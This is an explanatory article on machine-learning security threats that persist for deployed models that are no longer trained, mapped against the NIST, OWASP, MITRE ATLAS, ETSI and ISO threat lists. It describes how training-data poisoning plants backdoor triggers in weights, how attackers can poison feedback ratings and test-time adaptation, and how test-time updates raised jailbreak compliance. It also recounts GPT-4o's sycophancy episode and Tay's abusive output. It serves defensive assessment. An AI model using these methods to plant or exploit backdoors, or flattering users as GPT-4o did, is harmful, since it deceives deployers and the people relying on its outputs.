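# Which machine-learning security threats apply to deployed models that are not trained further

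## What it means for a model to be frozen, and how to check

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Inference means running the trained model on an input, such as a photograph, an invoice or a question, to get an output. Ordinary inference uses the weights but does not change them.

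A frozen model is a deployed model whose weights are no longer updated by training. The model provider trains and supplies the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or in its own work. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and the deployer sends it inputs over a network. A self-hosted model runs on infrastructure the deployer controls, usually from a file of weights. Either kind can be frozen, but the deployer can check this by inspecting the weights only if the model is self-hosted.

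Products tend to contain several models, so it is also necessary to check whether each one is frozen. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from an open community of security practitioners, gives the example of one request handled by a hosted general-purpose model, a self-hosted classifier and a fine-tuned search model.

### Where an attacker can act

A deployed model fits in one line:

y = f(x, c; w)

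Here x is the user's input, y is the output and w is the weights. Context data, c, is everything the system adds to the user's input at run time: the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), retrieved documents, tool results and stored memory. A plain image classifier may have no c. In a frozen model, w stays the same from one call to the next, while x and c can change.

An attacker has five places to act:

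- **The past of w.** Before the deployer ever received the model, someone may have tampered with the data it learned from (data poisoning) or changed its weights or training code directly (model poisoning). Both are upstream risks, in the sense that they arise before delivery.
- **The stored copy of w.** Whoever can write to the file or the server that holds the weights can replace or edit them.
- **The context data c.** Whoever can edit a document that the system later retrieves can influence the answer to a question somebody else asks.
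- **The input x.** An attacker can craft an input so that the model gives a wrong answer (evasion), or place instructions in a language model's input so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator (prompt injection).
- **Repeated queries on y.** By asking many times and studying the outputs, an attacker can learn about the training data or build a copy of the model. Enough queries can also just exhaust the service.

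Freezing w closes none of these. It does stop one thing, which is new training data reaching this particular set of weights.

### When the attack happens and when it takes effect

Poisoning can affect an organization that does no training itself, even though NIST, the US standards institute, correctly says in its plain-language summary that poisoning attacks "occur in the training phase".

An attack can happen long before the harm it causes. NIST's full classification, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by whether the attacker mounts them during training or deployment. It says that an attack meant to make a system unusable may start at either stage, "although its impacts are typically experienced at deployment time". Backdoors are the clearest example of this gap. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular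 trigger, such as a word or a pattern. An attacker might tamper with the training data in March and supply the trigger to the finished model in November, possibly with no visible sign in between.

Freezing a model when training ends rules out later poisoning of its weights, but the effects of any earlier poisoning remain. If the deployer does no training, someone else controlled that earlier period. OWASP's decision tree accounts for this by branching on who trains or fine-tunes the model. If the supplier does, the deployer still has to consider poisoning, which OWASP then calls supply-chain model poisoning.

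All of that assumes that T exists. Quite often it does not, and the people who describe the model as frozen are unaware of this.

### A checklist for hidden learning

| How a "frozen" model can still change | How to find out | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates a hosted model behind the same name | Look up whether the name is an alias or a fixed version; pin the fixed version and log it | New weights with a new training history; old test results lapse |
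| The provider keeps customer inputs for later training | Contract terms, account settings, retention rules | Poisoning of the next version by other customers; exposure of the deployer's own inputs |
| Somebody retrains periodically on production data | Ask for the date and data source of the last training run; compare file hashes over time | Data poisoning by anyone who can write to that data |
| Ratings or corrections feed back into training | Trace where each thumbs-up and each correction goes | Data poisoning by ordinary users |
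| A fine-tuned adapter sits on top of the base model | List and hash every weight file the server loads | Poisoned fine-tuning data; perhaps a second supplier |
| Devices take part in federated learning | Check whether devices send updates out or receive new weights | Model poisoning by any participant |
| The system updates weights at test time | Search the configuration for adaptation; compare weights in memory before and after traffic | Poisoning through ordinary queries |

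### Names, versions and hashes

The weights behind a product name can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year without changing its name. The update it completed on April 25, 2025 made the model much more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. OpenAI began rolling it back on April 28. A firm whose staff worked in ChatGPT that week used at least two different models, and had no reason to suspect this unless someone noticed the change in tone.

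Programming interfaces usually offer a version identifier that the deployer can pin. Deployers can't reliably tell from an identifier's form whether it is fixed, so they need to look it up in the provider's documentation. For older models, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* lists claude-opus-4-1 as an alias, which moves to the newest snapshot "typically within a week of the new release", and recommends the longer, dated form for production. From the 4.6 generation on, the short form claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself the snapshot, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Google Cloud has auto-updated aliases that always point to the latest stable model, and it lists gemini-2.5-pro as both an alias and a stable version.

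Pinning also works only until the provider retires the version. Google released gemini-1.5-pro-001 on May 24, 2024 and retired it on May 24, 2025. After a retirement, the deployer moves to new weights with a new upstream history and has to repeat the assessment.

With a self-hosted model there is a better tool. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a change to even one bit of the file gives a different fingerprint. The deployer records the hash on receipt and recomputes it whenever the server loads the file. If the two match, nobody has altered the file since the first reading. (A match cannot show that the file was clean to begin with. Converting or compressing the model also produces new weights, which need a hash of their own.)

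The deployer of a hosted model cannot do this, because it doesn't have the file. Running a fixed set of test inputs on a schedule and watching for drift is worthwhile, but it can't settle whether the weights changed. Anthropic states that the weights stay fixed for a given model ID, while the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them may change and occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. A changed answer may therefore have another cause, and the weights could also change without the tests detecting it, since a backdoor would not affect the answers to ordinary inputs. The deployer has to rely on the provider's statement that the model is frozen, and should get that statement in writing.

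### Learning from users

The best-known case of a deployed system learning the wrong things is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016. In less than a day, it was posting praise of Hitler. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it, and that it also had a "repeat after me" function, which made it post whatever a user had just typed.

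The echo involves no learning, so a frozen model with the same function would have embarrassed Microsoft just as badly. In the notation above, it is an attack through x. Picking up language requires something to persist between conversations, either in w or in a store of remembered phrases that feeds c. One way to tell the two apart is to check who sees the bad output, since an echo can't repeat language unprompted to users who had no part in the attack. Tay did this, according to PromptRiskDB's copy of a case study from the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation.

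Later chatbots learn from users more slowly than Tay did, through batches of ratings. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the model's flattery. Nobody was attacking the model, but the episode matters for security because it confirms that user ratings can influence the training of a very widely used product, and that a bad effect can enter this way and get past the provider's pre-launch tests.

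*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker could exploit that channel using only an ordinary user's ability to type prompts and rate responses. The attacker cannot write the responses, but can steer the model towards a chosen falsehood and reward it when it appears. The team simulated the resulting logs, mixed them with normal feedback so that a tenth of 2,000 examples were malicious, and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on the mixture. In two-way multiple-choice questions, the model's endorsement of a made-up animal rose from 5% to 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to about 81%. Dilution helped surprisingly little, since a hundred malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still gave 73%.

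Those alarming numbers come from forced-choice questions. When the team asked open questions, the model mostly went back to what it had known before. Even after training on 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it made the false claims in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was a worrying exception. After training on the standard 2,000-example set, the model wrote the vulnerable pattern in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit a model already partly has than to teach it a new fact. They could not test whatever filters commercial providers apply, so the size of the effect at a real provider is unknown.

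All of this affects the next version of the model, not one that is already frozen, so the upgrade policy matters as much as the current state of the weights.

The same goes for customer inputs that a provider stores and trains on later. OWASP calls this a common fear, but says that in the vast majority of cases providers do not use the input, and that a vendor who did so secretly would get caught. OWASP may be right, but it offers no figures. It also notes that some vendors let customers opt out of logging only under particular licences. The deployer should find the relevant clause and check that it covers the account staff actually use.

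Periodic in-house retraining on production data also changes a model, and it often escapes notice because a different team runs it. A fraud model retrained every month on the previous month's transactions is frozen for only a month at a time. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studied a related process in language models, continual pre-training, in which a finished model is trained on new text. It reports that when all of the new text was poisoned, the model's preference on a fact visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). With 90 to 100% poisoned text, over 55% of answers gave the false version. No real data stream is that heavily poisoned, so these figures mark an extreme. The more useful finding is that beliefs flipped abruptly between one saved version and the next, so a clean test on this month's model is weak evidence about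 next month's.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained separately and loaded on top of a base model. Adapters are easy to miss because a deployer who uses one may still truthfully report that the base model has not changed since it arrived. For security purposes, w includes everything set by training, including adapters. Adapters can be harmful despite their small size, and Hillel and colleagues used adapters of this kind to train their poisoned models. If the deployer did the fine-tuning, it is the trainer for that part of w, and the assessment should also cover the data it used.

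In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one model together. Each computes an update from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates and sends out new weights. Vassilev and colleagues report that model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning and in the supply chain. A participant in federated learning can send a malicious update directly, without having to get bad data past anyone else. A deployer can be taking part without having chosen to, for instance when a vendor's software on phones or medical scanners does so by default. Outgoing traffic and the vendor's documentation should show whether this is happening.

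### Models that learn while they answer

The last row of the checklist, test-time adaptation, doesn't fit the definition of inference because it updates the weights w on the same inputs the model is answering, with no correct answers to learn from. Each batch of inputs changes w slightly before the model returns its outputs. This can recover some of the accuracy a model loses when images stop looking like its training images, for example because the camera is dirty or the weather has changed.

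If the service is shared, one customer's inputs then help to set the weights used to answer another customer. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) examines how far an attacker can exploit this. The attacker can submit images to the service and has a copy of the original weights, for example from a public release, but cannot see or alter anyone else's images and does not know which adaptation method the service runs. The attacker wants a model that began clean to act as if it had a backdoor, so that images carrying the attacker's trigger should get a chosen label and everything else should look normal.

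Across three standard sets of degraded images, two kinds of trigger and five adaptation methods, the attack caused between 67% and 97% of triggered images to get the wrong label the attacker wanted, compared with less than 4% without the attack. The overall mix of predicted labels barely changed, so a deployer watching for a sudden increase in one label would have noticed little. Discarding uncertain-looking inputs did not help. Averaging the weights over time cut the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it back to about 41%.

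The attack requires the attacker's images and the victim's to be in the same batch, so a deployer who needs adaptation can block this route by never mixing customers in a batch and by restoring the original weights between customers. The tests used image classifiers on benchmark data. Still, for a system that adapts after deployment, even perfect evidence about the delivered weights is not enough, because the tampering happens after delivery.

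Language models can also be updated at test time. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method in which the model answers each question many times, treats the majority answer as correct, and updates its weights to favour it. They mixed jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get past a model's refusals) into a stream of mathematics problems. The updates strengthened whatever the model already tended to do. One small Qwen model complied with 22% of the prompts in one jailbreak collection before the updates and 10% after. On a second collection, its compliance rose from 82% to 94%. Performance on the mathematics problems fell in both cases. A Llama model scored 18.1% on them instead of 31.5%.

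When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instruction-following requests instead of jailbreaks, all three models they tested became more likely to comply with harmful requests and worse at mathematics. The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. Still, a system that learns from its traffic can apparently lose some of its safety training without an attacker, and a deployer who believes the model is frozen will not be looking for that.

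A file hash will usually miss test-time updates, because they change the copy of the weights in the computer's memory and leave the file on disk untouched. To detect them, the deployer has to compare the weights in memory before and after a period of traffic, or send the same input at both times with random sampling switched off and compare the outputs. A model can also change by accident. Some common image models keep running averages of their inputs, and if an engineer leaves the software in training mode, those averages shift with whatever users send.

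The term "test-time poisoning" has two meanings. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) uses it for malicious inputs that steer a model's online updates. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) uses it for attacks that work through prompts and demonstrations and leave the weights unchanged. Freezing a model prevents the first kind of attack but gives no protection against the second. When the term appears in a vendor's risk assessment, asking whether the weights change will show which meaning applies.

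### A frozen model in a system that keeps changing

If a model passes every check in the checklist, it is frozen, but the system around it almost certainly isn't. c changes throughout the day as staff add documents, engineers edit the system prompt, tools return new results, and memory fills up. As OWASP puts it, "The model is not the system", so security conclusions about the model do not automatically apply to the system.

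OpenAI made both kinds of change to ChatGPT in April 2025. Late one Sunday, its engineers edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery but left the weights unchanged. The next day they began replacing the weights, which took about 24 hours. A user would have seen only that ChatGPT was behaving differently again.

Whether the problem is in c or w determines where to look after an incident. If an attacker has planted something in c, someone can find the document or memory entry and delete it, but w has no such entry. People easily confuse the two because a system with memory seems to learn: it can store a customer's name or repeat a false claim from an earlier session. Clearing the memory, disconnecting the documents and asking again in a new session can help tell them apart. If the behaviour stops, it probably came from c. If it persists, the cause may be in w or in a filter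 or router between the model and the user. To run this test, the deployer needs a record of which prompt, document index, tools and model version were running together on the day of the incident.

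## How the main security taxonomies sort threats to a frozen model

A threat taxonomy is a published classification of attacks. Security teams mostly use one as a checklist, striking out the attacks that cannot happen to their system and assigning someone to handle each of the others. Teams that deploy a frozen model tend to strike out "training data poisoning" by mistake, because their firm trains nothing and several of the best-known taxonomies have a heading or column that seems to confirm that the threat is irrelevant to them.

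In a hypothetical case, an insurer downloads a language model with public weights and runs it on its own servers to sort incoming claims. Before the developer released the model, someone tampered with its training data so that a certain phrase in a claim makes the model mark that claim as routine. The insurer never trains the model. If it goes through a list of threats and finds no applicable entry for this backdoor, either it has misread the list or the list has a gap.

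### Stage, goal and capability in the NIST taxonomy

NIST AI 100-2, the full classification by Vassilev and colleagues, separates predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It then sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The insurer's model uses generative technology for a predictive task, a combination the document mentions, so both the predictive and generative parts of the classification apply.

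Most misreadings start with the division between training and deployment. Poisoning falls under training, while evasion and attempts to extract private data fall under deployment. Research surveys often present this division as a table listing each attack and its timing. If an insurer using a downloaded model filters such a table for "deployment", its assessment will omit backdoors planted during training. The timing column accurately records when the attacker acts, but the insurer needs to know whether the attacker could have acted before the download. It is worth adding a column for this, which for a model from outside would read "yes" for every training-stage attack.

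The real incidents in the document can reinforce the error. Besides Tay, Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter, and others who submitted near-identical variants of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it misclassified the family. In all three cases the attackers made their poisoned samples after the model's release and relied on continuous updates. Freezing the weights would have prevented that kind of learning, but it would not protect the insurer, whose attacker had finished before the release. Vassilev and colleagues also consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, which is a fair reason to rate the threat as less likely but not to delete the row.

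Sorting threats by the attacker's goal is more helpful. The document distinguishes attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and for generative models it adds misuse, meaning attempts to get around the owner's restrictions. Poisoning aimed at availability makes the whole model worse, so it usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. The insurer's backdoor is an integrity attack that affects only claims containing the phrase, so the model can still score well on all other claims.

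Capability is the most useful of these criteria for a frozen model because it concerns what an attacker can reach. NIST lists six capabilities for predictive models and four for generative ones, with some overlap. One of the six, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. The others apply to the insurer as follows.

| Capability in the NIST list | What the attacker can do | Position once the insurer's model is frozen |
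|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or change training examples | No new opportunity, but the attacker used it before release |
| Source code control | Change the learning code or its libraries | Over for the original training; still open for libraries on the insurer's server |
| Model control | Change the weights | Over for the original training; still open to anyone who can write to the stored file |
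| Testing data control | Change the inputs the deployed model receives | Open, since claimants write the claims |
| Query access | Submit inputs and see outputs | Open to anyone who can submit a claim and learn the result |
| Resource control | Change documents or web pages the model reads at run time | Open if the system retrieves any |

Vassilev and colleagues remark that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. NIST uses "testing data" here to mean the inputs that reach the model in use. Engineers normally use the term for the examples they hold back to measure accuracy, so a reader could wrongly think the attacker tampers with the evaluation set.

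Even when read correctly, the remark can lead a deployer to overestimate the protection gained by accepting inputs only from trusted people, who can supply a trigger without knowing it. The document cites face-recognition backdoors that respond to sunglasses or earrings, and poisoned language models that fail whenever a query contains a particular word. Targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a few chosen cases, needs no run-time access. Restricting access is still worthwhile, but it works best against an attacker who has to deliver an unusual trigger in person.

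The document also classifies poisoning differently in different places. The chapter on generative models puts both data poisoning and model poisoning under supply chain attacks, which is the right heading for the insurer. The index of attack identifiers at the front lists only model poisoning (NISTAML.051) under that heading. It lists backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) under integrity and, for generative models, privacy. Anyone who searches the index for supply chain threats will therefore miss data poisoning. The insurer can't tell from outside whether someone tampered with the data or edited the weights, so it should record both identifiers.

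The taxonomy also excludes attacks on the surrounding computer platform, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. The insurer therefore needs another list to cover an intruder who breaks into the server and swaps the weight file. NIST offers the document as voluntary guidance and does not recommend how much risk to accept. If a vendor claims to be "compliant with NIST AI 100-2", the deployer should ask what the vendor did.

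### The OWASP decision tree

OWASP has two AI projects that are easily confused. The AI Exchange is a guide of more than 300 pages to threats against every kind of AI. The Top 10 for LLM Applications is a short ranked list of threats to software built on large language models (LLMs).

OWASP's Exchange sorts threats into three groups. Development-time threats arise while an organisation is getting data and training or obtaining a model. Input threats work through ordinary use of the model, and runtime threats cover other attacks on the system in operation, such as theft of inputs or changes to the deployed weights. The first group matters for a frozen model because OWASP counts downloading a model as development time. The insurer's backdoor therefore belongs in the chapter *Development-time threats*, which covers data poisoning, model poisoning in the development environment and supply-chain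 model poisoning. The insurer develops nothing, so it might well skip that chapter.

The decision tree is a safer place to start because it begins with facts the deployer knows. One of its questions is who trains or fine-tunes the model. If the answer is "you", OWASP points to data poisoning, either in the organisation's own environment or through poisoned data from a third party, and to direct tampering with the model during development. If the answer is "the supplier", OWASP points to supply-chain model poisoning.

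Data poisoning still applies when the insurer answers "the supplier", but it now falls under the broader entry "model poisoning". On the supplier branch, OWASP tells the deployer to seek assurance that the provider prevents model poisoning during development, "including data poisoning". The entry's name is unfortunate because many people use "model poisoning" only for direct changes to weights or training code, and they could easily conclude that the entry doesn't cover poisoned data.

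A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model can't give one answer to the question of who trained it, because the supplier trained the base model and the firm trained it further. If the firm picks "you", it may protect its own fine-tuning data carefully but never ask where the base model came from. OWASP's engineering primer suggests recording responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label. The deployer should therefore identify who trained each set of weights, including adapters.

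The tree also has a question about who runs the model, and the answer doesn't depend on who trained the model. The insurer runs the model itself, so it must consider runtime model poisoning, where an attacker changes the deployed copy. If it had used the provider's hosted version, the provider would have been largely responsible for preventing this. A model with public weights can also run at a paid hosting service. In that case one company trained the model and another runs it, so "the supplier" can mean either firm within the same assessment, and a good answer from the host doesn't cover the training.

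The rest of the tree adds threats that apply whether or not the model is frozen. Prompt injection applies because the insurer's model reads text from strangers, and evasion applies because the model classifies. Resource exhaustion applies to every organisation. The first question about leaked training data is whether the organisation trains the model, and the insurer can answer no. OWASP also says that any data the system inserts into the input should be treated like training data. If the insurer's system retrieves old claims to help with new ones, those claims can leak.

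OWASP also uses "data poisoning" for tampering with documents in a retrieval collection. In the notation introduced earlier, that is an attack on c, and it can happen to a model whose weights no longer change. A deployer who searches the Exchange for "data poisoning" and rules out every match because the model is frozen will rule out a run-time threat that still applies, along with the upstream one. The deployer can avoid this by checking which data was poisoned and whether the model reads it during training or during use.

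OWASP provides two threat maps for ready-made models, one for self-hosting and one for external hosting. The questions that accompany external hosting cover where the model runs, how long the vendor keeps data, what it logs or monitors, and whether it trains on customers' inputs. These questions are about the deployer's data and would not reveal a backdoor already in the weights, so the deployer should also ask the decision tree's question about training.

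If a threat applies in theory, OWASP has the deployer consider whether it could cause real harm and whether anyone would benefit. Its example is a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph. A patient normally has no reason to want a wrong diagnosis, but does if compensation depends on it. At an insurer, money depends on nearly every output, so the backdoor remains a relevant threat.

*FRAME* (2025), a research framework for rating attacks on machine-learning systems, also starts from the system. It scores risks using the deployment environment, the characteristics of each attack technique and findings from earlier research, and is intended for users who know the system but not the attack literature. This is a better basis for deciding which threats apply than a timing column, but it still depends on a complete description of the system. If the insurer writes "no training" in its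 system profile and doesn't say where the weights came from, it omits the fact that makes the backdoor possible. The profile needs to record the origin of each set of weights, whichever tool the insurer uses.

### Supply chain and poisoning in the 2026 OWASP Top 10

OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3, 2026. In order, it lists prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (too many permissions or too much autonomy), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper handling of outputs. Freezing the weights removes none of the ten. At most, it narrows data and model poisoning by ruling out attacks on future fine-tuning.

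The insurer's case falls on the boundary between LLM04, Supply Chain, and LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning. These categories also overlapped in the previous edition. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers third-party pre-trained models and says attackers can manipulate them through tampering or poisoning. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce backdoors, among other things. A downloaded model with a backdoor from poisoned data fits both descriptions.

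The overlap remains in the 2026 edition. The supply chain entry extends to third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts, all of which an attacker could poison, tamper with or replace, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. The poisoning entry now also covers subversion of fine-tuning, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the document.

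OWASP's AI Exchange offers a workable way to divide them. Its table linking threats to the 2026 list matches manipulated pre-trained models to LLM04, and the general problem of poisoned data and models to LLM05. The insurer can likewise make LLM04 the main entry, since the backdoor arrived with a third party's model, and cross-refer to LLM05 for what the attacker did. If it gives the two entries to different teams, it should tell each team about the other's entry. Otherwise, the procurement team may check the download's origin and assume the machine-learning team is handling poisoning, while the machine-learning team closes the entry because the firm does no training.

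The OWASP ranking is mainly expert opinion checked against recorded incidents, and it does not measure which threats apply. Invicti reports that OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Cyber Security News gives the same totals and roughly the same weights.

Two entries ranked very differently in the vote and in the incident record. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* also reports. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the incident record can't rule out that practitioners are overestimating the threat. Misinformation showed the reverse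 pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

Poisoning was not one of the two, but it fell from fourth place to fifth. It fell because excessive agency rose from sixth to third, which also pushed supply chain from third to fourth. Poisoning and supply chain kept their order relative to each other and to the two entries above them, so the drop isn't evidence that the danger of poisoning is receding.

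A low incident count would be weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because an incident enters a public database as poisoning only after someone notices it and traces its cause. If a backdoor led the insurer's model to approve a fraudulent claim, the insurer would probably record it as an ordinary model error.

An appendix to the 2026 list maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, which is useful for an organisation that has to report against several. Invicti names all nine, which include MITRE ATLAS and two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1. The appendix doesn't cover AI 100-2, the attack taxonomy discussed above, so the insurer has to do that mapping itself.

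### Attack chains in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, the MITRE catalogue that includes the Tay case study, describes an attack as a chain of steps. It groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's aim at each step, such as gaining initial access or keeping a foothold. One technique is Poison Training Data. Another, AI Supply Chain Compromise, falls under initial access and covers models as well as data, software and hardware. A third is inserting a backdoor trigger into an input.

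The insurer's case uses all three. The attacker poisons the data, the insurer downloads the model trained on it into its own systems, and months later a claim containing the phrase arrives. This format shows more clearly than any timing column why poisoning still matters after training stops, because it presents the early and late steps as parts of the same attack.

ATLAS lists Poison Training Data both under the attacker's preparations and under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. The persistence label suits frozen models because they get no later training that might weaken a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that most backdoors planted through federated learning fade if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly, because training continues without them. Freezing a model can prevent further poisoning, but it can also preserve a backdoor that is already there.

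A team can go wrong by using the catalogue as a search list for its own logs. The poisoning took place on someone else's computers, perhaps years earlier, and the insurer's records will show only a normal download and, later, an odd claim. Finding no trace of Poison Training Data in those records is not evidence that it didn't happen. The case studies in ATLAS also don't show how common an attack is. Vassilev and colleagues point out that several of its evasion cases are demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

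### ETSI and ISO/IEC 27090

ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets baseline requirements for securing AI and does not try to classify every attack. It based them on a British government code of practice, published them as technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025, and has since made them a European Standard, EN 304 223. OWASP, which maps the British code to its own controls, lists 13 principles, including modelling the threats to a system, securing its supply chain, documenting data, models and prompts, and testing.

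None of the ETSI standard's principles is specifically about backdoors in downloaded models. The insurer's case comes up under threat modelling and supply chain security, but only if someone thinks to raise it. A team could have a respectable supplier process on paper without ever having considered poisoning, so the duties in the standard are best combined with one of the attack lists to identify the threats.

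ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to a threat list, since it gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. OWASP says it contributed 70 pages to the work and that its own summary of AI security essentials aligns completely with the standard. That summary includes corrupted models from outside suppliers, so ISO/IEC 27090 should also cover the insurer's backdoor.

ISO/IEC 27090 may not be final, since OWASP still describes the AI Exchange's founder as working on it. The related European document that OWASP mentions, prEN 18282, has a prefix that marks it as a draft. When a supplier cites either document, the deployer should ask for the version and date and check them against the standards body's catalogue. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a supplier that offers a "certificate" against it should explain who issued the certificate and what they examined.

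### One backdoored model in every list

The table below applies each list to the insurer's model. It assumes that the insurer knows the model came from outside and has never retrained it, but doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor. In every row, the insurer can rule out the threat only with evidence about the weights, not from the date of the last training run.

| List | Where the backdoored download belongs | Likely mistake | What the insurer should record |
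|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) and supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Filtering for deployment-time attacks | Tampering possible before delivery; claimants can supply a trigger |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Supply-chain model poisoning, because the supplier trains | Skipping the development-time chapter, or deleting every match for "data poisoning" | Origin of each set of weights; runtime model poisoning as a separate threat, because the insurer runs the model |
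| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | LLM04 Supply Chain, with a cross-reference to LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Treating a lower rank as a sign that the threat no longer applies | One owner for both entries |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data, then AI Supply Chain Compromise, then insertion of the trigger | Looking for the poisoning step in the insurer's own logs | The whole chain, marking the steps the insurer could observe |
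| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements on threat modelling and supply chain security | Accepting a general supplier process that never considers poisoning | The specific threat, taken from one of the attack lists |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats from externally supplied models | Accepting a claim of conformity without a version | Version, date and status of the text the supplier used |
| *FRAME* | Risk score based on the system's profile | Writing "no training" and omitting the model's origin | Who trained the model, where the file came from and who can submit inputs |

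## Training data poisoning and backdoors already in the weights

Training data poisoning still matters after training ends. An attacker tampers with the data to change the weights, and a frozen model uses those weights for every answer.

### How poisoned examples become behaviour

A training program uses a number called the loss to measure how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the usual loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the desired output. A probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and a probability of 99% gives about 0.01. The program changes the weights in many small steps, each of which should lower the average loss.

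Nothing in this procedure separates honest examples from malicious ones. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, describe the training of a backdoored model as the minimisation of two losses added together. In the notation of the first section, the program looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w) = L_clean(w) + L_poison(w)

L_clean is the average loss on ordinary examples. L_poison is the average loss on examples that pair a trigger with the output the attacker wants. (An attacker who contributes only a sliver of a large dataset has less influence on the total than this formula suggests, but the process is the same.) For the insurer's claims model it would go roughly like this:

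1. The attacker gets some examples into the training data that contain a certain phrase and the label "routine", whatever else the claim says.
2. At first the model gives many of these claims a different label. L_poison is high, so the program adjusts the weights to reduce it.
3. Ordinary claims don't contain the phrase. The program can therefore reach weights that label ordinary claims correctly and also label anything with the phrase "routine", and both losses end up low.
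4. Training ends. The provider ships the weights without the examples.

When the insurer later runs the model on a claim that contains the phrase, the model answers "routine" because its weights already link the phrase to that answer. This requires no new learning, so a ban on further training doesn't prevent it. The insurer also can't look for a separate "backdoor" section in the file, because the same training process produced both the backdoor and the model's normal behavior.

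*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that customers who pay someone else to train a network, or who start from a network that someone else has trained, might not notice a backdoor. The paper's backdoored networks, which included a classifier of handwritten digits, reached state-of-the-art accuracy on the customer's own training and validation samples but behaved badly on specific inputs that the attacker had chosen, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have accepted them.

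### What each kind of poisoning needs at run time

Poisoned weights cause harm only when the deployed model receives an input that triggers the poisoned behavior. Depending on the attack, this can be any input or only a quite specific kind.

| Kind | What it needs at run time | What it could look like at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Nothing beyond ordinary use | The model sorts claims badly across the board |
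| Targeted poisoning | A particular ordinary input | The model waves through claims that involve one repair firm |
| Backdoor | A trigger that someone supplies | The model marks any claim with a certain phrase as routine |

An ordinary acceptance test usually detects sabotage. Freezing the weights helps a little, because a test result stays valid as long as the weights and the inputs stay the same.

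Targeted poisoning is harder to catch, because a test reveals it only by asking about the poisoned topic. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted text favouring one side in 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as text that preferred one printer maker to another or claimed that California is larger than Texas. The finished models were consistently biased towards the attacker's choice. This attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks the question is exposed to the bias.

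A backdoor needs a trigger, but the trigger can be a whole topic instead of a particular word. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compares triggers made of specific words with triggers defined by meaning, such as any question about a certain politician or company. Ordinary users supply the second kind unknowingly when they ask about the subject, so a backdoor of this kind differs little from targeted poisoning.

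In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that both sorts of trigger worked and left the model's general performance largely intact. Topic triggers were generally better at making a model negative about something. Neither sort was much good at making it positive. (Zhang and colleagues did get models to favour a product, but they only measured which of two competitors the model preferred, which is a lower bar than praise.)

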